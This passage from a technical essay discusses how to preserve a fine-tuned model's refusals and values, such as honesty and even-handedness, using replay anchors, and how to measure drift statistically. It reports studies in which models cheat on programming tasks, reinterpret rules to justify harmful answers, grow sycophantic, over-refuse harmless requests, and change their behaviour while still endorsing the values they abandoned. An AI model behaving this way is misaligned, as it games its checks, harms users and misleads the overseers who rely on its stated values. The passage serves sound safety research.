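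They got better results with conversations in which a user facing a dilemma asks for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations cut the rate to about 1%, matching the effect of about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%. This suggests that replies stored in the bank should include their reasons, for example that the applicant needs evidence of leadership because an employer will look for it.

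A good action without a reason can support several interpretations. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In the first copy's documents, the reason was that the cheeses were affordable, and in the second's, that they were American. The researchers then trained both copies on identical examples of the preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Similarly, correcting a wrong amount is consistent with either honesty or a habit of looking for faults.

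The same method worked on the kind of dilemmas Anthropic had studied. Training on explanatory documents and then on examples reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on examples with written reasoning reduced them to 48% and 14%. Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that models sometimes reinterpreted their own rules to justify harm. In one model, explaining the values behind the rules cut this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%. These experiments test how well a learned value generalizes, not whether it survives later training on something else.

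OpenAI used hard cases more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations for 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains such as medicine and law. They asked for situations with competing values, conflicting interests or uncertain facts, where simply refusing or being agreeable would not be enough. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the material for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well.

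The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of standard training on 44 of 53 other tests and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. When the extra conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Values may thus carry over between topics more readily than refusals do. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an unwanted trait can carry over too, since models that learned a sycophantic character in one domain were also sycophantic in others. If this holds for the bank, anchors about letters might help protect honest advice on loans, but flattery in the mortgage data might also affect comments on letters.

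Training a model on examples with agreed answers doesn't guarantee that it will learn the value behind them. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will try to prove false statements that a user presents as true. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on about 13,000 problems, 90% of which targeted this behavior, reduced its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%. That experiment tried to teach a model honesty, and using the bank to preserve honesty that a model already has may be easier.

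### Whether the values survive later training

Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the benefits lasted. They trained versions of a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution, then gave them reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded good behavior, so it tested whether the benefits would survive training that pushed in the same direction, whereas mortgage training would push in a different direction or in none.

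Jagadeesh and colleagues set a harder test by fine-tuning their model on inaccurate and harmful medical advice. Its scores on health fell somewhat less than those of a comparison model, and its scores on other alignment tests fell far less. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so, as they acknowledge, the difference might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the hard cases.

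Results are also mixed for values taught before a model learns to follow instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the benefits of training on documents about well-behaved AI persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the effects of training on documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear after training on reasoning. *Open Character Training* (2025) reported that trained traits mostly reappeared after an out-of-character first reply, but this tests resistance to the contents of the conversation, not to further training.

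In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on documents about fictional dispatchers who assign crews to trading ships and follow a fair-minded charter even when a cheaper crew is available. They then fine-tuned the model to assign crews itself, using 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favored the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

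Next, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with conflicts in which the dispatcher chose profit. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other 8,028 examples were consistent with the charter but did almost nothing to keep the model following it, because they were equally consistent with seeking profit. They resemble the letter with the wrong amount, which doesn't counteract an increase in the weight on kindness. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

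The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. A model trained to seek profit did so 92% of the time, but 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favored the charter. Both motives still weakened in another mixture, where 10% of the examples favored the charter, 10% favored profit and the rest fit both. Of these experiments, this one is closest to using anchors against contrary data, and it suggests that examples of the right choice can't fully cancel an equal number of wrong ones. The bank's mortgage data probably contain few such direct conflicts, but even a few replies that put a sale ahead of honesty could matter.

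*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested a more realistic set of values. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favor America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward either cheating on programming tasks or giving harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

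The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of training, while the preference for America often weakened, even when the researchers kept rewarding it. After training on harmful answers, lying increased in the original model but barely increased in the character-trained models. After training on cheating, however, lying rose in one of the character-trained models. The character-trained models had learned to cheat on programming, but they still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks.

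Character training did little to stop the behavior that the later training rewarded. Halfway through that later training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were similar. The models often kept the rule in name but narrowed its scope. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rule didn't apply, for instance because the weapon was small. A borderline anchor might help with this kind of failure, since it concerns where the rule applies.

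One part of the study resembles replay. During training on programming tasks, about a quarter of each training step consisted of questions about the model's principles, and answers that followed those principles were rewarded. Some of the questions were about gaming a measure of success. The models still cheated on the programming tasks as much as they did without the questions. Anchors in ordinary conversation may therefore fail to protect a value in a different kind of work. If the bank's model also fills in loan applications, some honesty anchors should have it fill in applications as well as answer questions about honesty.

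Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference to what survived, though it helped in Anthropic's work on acquisition. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model for each version of the rules, so they could have missed a modest effect. It is also possible that reasons help a model apply a value in new situations but can't protect that value against direct rewards for the opposite behavior.

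### Clear-cut or borderline anchors for values

The main argument for clear-cut anchors is that people agree on the right response. The bank can store a correction of the wrong amount without first deciding how blunt its model should be. The value is also easy to see in the example, and reviewers can quickly spot a bad stored reply.

But the model may keep such behavior without anchors. Kaplan's model kept turning down unnecessary resources after training on correct medical advice, and truthfulness scores stayed largely stable in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests. If the same applies to mortgage training, anchors for obvious honesty would waste space in the buffer. This depends on the new data, though, since training on harmful advice did weaken such behavior in Kaplan's model.

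Borderline anchors show how the model weighs one value against another, which an example without a conflict can't do. In the eulogy case, how often the model mentions the repetition shows how it balances candor and comfort.

A stored reply can turn a contested judgment into a rule. Suppose three of five reviewers would mention the eulogy's repetition, and the bank stores a reply that does so. Used as a hard label, that reply trains the model to mention the repetition every time. In the toy model, this raises the weight on truth (a) and lowers the weight on kindness (b) for every customer. If a rose to 1.5 and b fell to 0.5, the model would criticize a child's birthday poem (T = 1, K = 3) half the time instead of 12% of the time, even though the reviewers never considered that case.

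The same problem is more serious for even-handedness, because reviewers may share a political outlook. Bhatia and colleagues' models took on the stances in their training data within a small fraction of the training run. A few anchors on contested policies could therefore teach a model the opinions of the people who wrote the anchors.

Soft targets avoid this push by preserving the original mixture of replies, but as with refusals, they also preserve any mistakes in it. However, both replies to the eulogy may be acceptable. If so, the exact ratio of 11 to 9 hardly matters, and the bank mainly needs to prevent replies outside the acceptable range.

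Cases like the weaker job letter avoid much of the dilemma. The applicant's hopes give the model a reason to flatter, but nearly everyone would agree that an honest answer serves the applicant better. The 164 ship examples show that a few clear choices between competing motives can have a large influence, though they overturned a value instead of preserving one. None of these studies directly compared clear-cut anchors with and without a conflict, or either kind with borderline anchors, during later fine-tuning.

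The same influence makes errors in the anchors harmful. Two wrong replies among 100 anchors would be 2% of the buffer, the same share that reversed the dispatcher's choices. The comparison is loose, because the two replies would be a much smaller share of the whole mortgage run, but it justifies having several people check every anchor that involves a conflict. Where the reviewers disagree, soft targets are safer than a stored reply, as they are for borderline refusals.

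## Combining both kinds of anchor and testing what was kept

Suppose the bank raises its budget to 200 anchors, enough to include both clear-cut and borderline examples of every behavior it cares about. The mechanisms and experiments described so far suggest how to divide these anchors, but nobody has tested the resulting procedure as a whole, and its proportions are only illustrative.

### Dividing 200 places

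The engineers start by listing behaviors and topics, because an anchor does little to preserve behavior on inputs that share few features with it. Their list has Qi and colleagues' 11 categories of harmful request and three values: honesty, even-handedness and concern for the customer's interests.

The engineers should also check the new data for behavior that is right there but would be wrong elsewhere. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 answers that rightly recommended keeping or sharing data, for instance so that other scientists could repeat a study. The models then gave bad advice about private data, such as the records of an app's users, in 12% to 31% of cases, up from at most 2.4%. Mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but 50 examples about private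 data brought the rate back to its original level. The bank's model might likewise learn from mortgage data to ask for payslips and pass them on, so the engineers add care with personal data as a 15th item.

| Group | Places | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut examples, 4 for each item | 60 | The original model's own answers, checked and stored |
| Boundary pairs, 4 for each item | 120 | The original model's probabilities, computed on its own answers |
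| Reserve for items that a trial run damages | 20 | Same as the group each one joins |

The clear-cut examples guard against the loss of a whole region of behavior, which borderline anchors resist only weakly. Four per item may provide much of this protection, as the earlier example with identical refusals suggested. For each kind of harmful request, the engineers could use three refusals and one ordinary question that the model answers. Requests that the model refuses about nine times in ten are better than ones it always refuses, because they best resist a gradual loss of steepness. For honesty and the other values, the clear-cut examples should include a conflict, as the weaker job letter does, because an example without one can't resist a change in how the model weighs truth against kindness.

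The boundary pairs help keep the boundary from shifting slightly, and their harmless halves keep the model from learning to refuse a whole topic. Some pairs should include prompts that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer, which the engineers can find with the binary search described earlier. They should vary the subtopic, format and length of the pairs so that the boundary doesn't come to depend on those features. In López-Ávila and colleagues' data, prompts written to set lengths led to more refusals than prompts of natural length, and the gap was largest for prompts of two to eight words.

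Some items, such as self-harm, may have too few borderline requests. Zheng and colleagues' selection algorithm handles such cases by filling the smallest group first and sharing its unused places equally among the rest.

Next, the engineers remove examples with wrong or disputed labels. Zheng and colleagues discarded more of the hardest images as their subsets shrank, from none when they kept half of CIFAR-10 to 30% of the dataset when they kept a tenth. The engineers should remove confident errors, such as a harmless request stored with a refusal, rather than the requests nearest the boundary. Relabeling with the original model's usual response removes most of these errors. Reviewers then check whether that response fits the bank's policy. If it doesn't, or if they can't agree, the engineers should remove the request, unless the reviewers would accept either response, as with the eulogy.

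Soft targets matter mainly for the boundary pairs, because training on a stored refusal initially does little to change how the model responds to a clear-cut request. López-Ávila and colleagues instead used hard labels for refusals and soft targets for every harmless example, including the answers from an outside dataset that led to more over-refusal than the model's own. This suits a developer who wants a stricter boundary, but one who wants to keep the old boundary should use soft targets on both sides of it.

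The engineers fine-tune a trial copy with 180 anchors before filling the last 20 places. They give these places to the items that lost the most but still retain some of the behavior, since a few more anchors can't restore a behavior that has almost disappeared.

### Three tests of preservation

A single score can't detect every kind of loss, so the engineers run three tests on both the original and the fine-tuned model.

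The simplest test uses new clear-cut requests and reports a separate result for each item. It detects the collapse of a whole region or a single topic, and it should count garbled replies separately from refusals and answers. General safety tests are a poor substitute. Bakman and colleagues' models gave bad answers less than 1% of the time on a standard set of questions for broad misalignment, even after training that had damaged their privacy advice. Kaplan found a similar pattern after training on correct medical advice. The share of harmful requests refused fell by 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning off, but the share of aligned answers about unnecessary resources fell by only 2 points for Llama and rose by 5 for Qwen. The refusal figures are rough because they come from only 35 requests.

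New boundary pairs test for small shifts in behavior. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to test questions from ten language datasets, usually changing the right answer. They called a model consistent on a set of these questions only if it answered all of them correctly. Models performed up to 25% worse on the edited questions than on the originals. The bank's model would be consistent on the invoice pair if it refused to write the fake invoice and explained how to spot one.

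The engineers should also score each side separately. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the harmful halves and 0% on the harmless ones, and never gets both halves of a pair right. Gardner and colleagues caution that these tests can reveal a misplaced boundary but can't confirm a correct one, because nobody can write every nearby case. They also advise against consulting a model while writing the pairs, so that the test doesn't center on one model's quirks. The bank needs some pairs written without a model, plus others that the engineers choose because the original model is uncertain about them.

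The last test measures agreement with the original model, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed language models with the full versions on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. Answers were most likely to switch when the model's top two options had similar probabilities.

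The engineers can average the absolute difference |p − p₀| between the new refusal rate p and the original rate p₀ across requests. With two possible behaviors, each difference equals the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with the originals, token by token. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation. The more common KL divergence was harder to interpret across reports, because the same value could imply very different numbers of changed tokens. Both studies concern compression, so the exact figures may not carry over to fine-tuning.

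Random variation also produces disagreement. If the engineers sample 20 responses from each of two identical models that refuse half the time, the two refusal rates will differ by about 13 points on average. They therefore need to compare the original model with itself and use that result as the baseline.

### Why the test prompts should differ from the anchors

A test set drawn the same way as the anchors will make preservation look better than it is. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) confirms that networks can memorize their replay buffer perfectly and finds that the buffer represents the old task poorly near the edges of the region where the network performs well. Even new requests will overstate preservation if they leave out the same kinds of cases as the anchors. In the earlier two-feature example, a test made up of invoice requests would have missed the change among identity-theft requests.

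Format can create the same kind of gap. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code mixed with harmless chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% of the same questions when the prompt asked for the answer in a template resembling code. Mortgage data are far less harmful than deliberately insecure code, so any such effect should be smaller, but the bank should still place some test requests inside mortgage applications.

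The same caution applies to the 50 privacy examples that worked so well for Bakman and colleagues, who took both the examples and the test questions from a single generated set. Other questions about privacy might need more examples. López-Ávila and colleagues took their test pairs from an earlier set of prompts with different subtopics, but they had not finished checking it for near-duplicates of the training data. The bank could have different people write the test requests, search for near-duplicates, and leave a few subtopics out of the anchors to test separately.

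Selecting requests by their measured refusal rate can also make an unchanged model appear to drift. Suppose the engineers call a request clear-cut if the model refuses it 20 times out of 20. A request with a true refusal rate of 95% passes this check 36% of the time. When it does, its measured rate falls by 5 points on average in the next test of the same model. The engineers should therefore measure the original model again with fresh samples after choosing the test requests.

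### How many prompts the tests need

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts n needed to detect a difference δ between models A and B:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

K is the number of responses per prompt, σ² is the average variance of a single response to a given prompt, and ω² measures how much the true difference varies between prompts. At a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ), the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85.

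Suppose fine-tuning lowers every logit by 0.4. A 50% refusal rate falls to about 40%, and a 99% rate falls to about 98.5%. If all the prompts in a test start at the same rate, ω² is zero and σ² is p(1 − p). With one response per prompt, the borderline test needs

7.85 × (0.250 + 0.240) / 0.0987² ≈ 400 prompts per model,

and the clear-cut test needs

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0146) / 0.00485² ≈ 8,200.

The next table adds two larger changes. The smallest numbers are rough, because the formula assumes a large sample.

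| Change | Borderline refusal rate | Prompts per model | Clear-cut refusal rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits fall by 0.4 | 50% → 40% | 400 | 99% → 98.5% | 8,200 |
| Logits fall by 2 | 50% → 12% | 20 | 99% → 93% | 170 |
| Steepness falls to zero | 50% → 50% | can't detect it | 99% → 50% | 10 |

Borderline prompts are therefore the more sensitive test of small drift, whichever anchors are best for training. A small shift d in the logit changes the refusal rate by about d·p(1 − p), and the variance of a response is p(1 − p), so the number of prompts needed to detect the shift is roughly proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). The same curvature that makes borderline anchors resist small drift thus makes borderline prompts good at detecting it. But a test using only prompts with a 50% refusal rate would miss a complete loss of steepness, which about ten clear-cut prompts could detect.

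Kaplan makes a similar point about rare failures. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, so Kaplan advises writing questions where the model's starting score isn't near either end of the scale.

Borderline requests are scarce, but the engineers can sample several responses to each one. If the true change varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 47 borderline requests with ten responses each would be as precise as the 400 with one response each. With 20 responses each, the engineers would still need about 28 requests, because more responses don't reduce the variation between requests.

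Related prompts provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. All rewordings of a request, and both halves of a pair, should count as one group in the bank. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that when both models answer the same prompts, people using sample-size calculators often apply the correction for this to one model's variance instead of the variance of the difference. This halves the number of prompts they think they need.

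Testing 15 items separately also creates false alarms. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 54%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this with Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. At the strictest threshold for 15 items, each item needs about 720 borderline prompts instead of 400.

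### Recognizing common errors

Tests that use only harmful requests can make rising over-refusal look like success. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on refusals alone, unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. In the bank's results, over-refusal would appear as worse scores on the harmless halves of the boundary pairs, with steady or better scores on the harmful halves. The most likely cause is a set of refusals stored as hard labels, so the engineers should switch those to soft targets or add more harmless halves.

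A failure in one topic barely affects the average. If refusals on one of 15 equally weighted items fall from 99% to 50%, the overall rate drops by only 3.3 points. The remedy is to add more anchors from the damaged topic.

Borderline behavior can also harden, meaning that the model starts to treat uncertain requests as settled. Suppose, as in the earlier example with a balanced pair of hard labels, that the refusal rate rises from 55% to 88% on half of the borderline requests and falls from 45% to 12% on the other half. The average stays at 50%, and the score on boundary pairs may rise, but the refusal rate on each request has moved by 33 points. Only the agreement test detects this. Some banks would welcome a sharper rule, but a bank that wants to keep the model's old behavior should replace the hard labels on those requests.

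A fault that the anchors have preserved from the original model produces the opposite pattern, with close agreement between the models but poor results against the bank's policy. The engineers can find such faults by sorting the test requests into four groups by whether each model handled them correctly. Dutta and colleagues' measure counts only the two groups that one model got right and the other got wrong, so the bank also has to count the group that both got wrong, which contains the preserved faults. More anchors with the same targets won't fix these faults, so the engineers have to correct the original model first.
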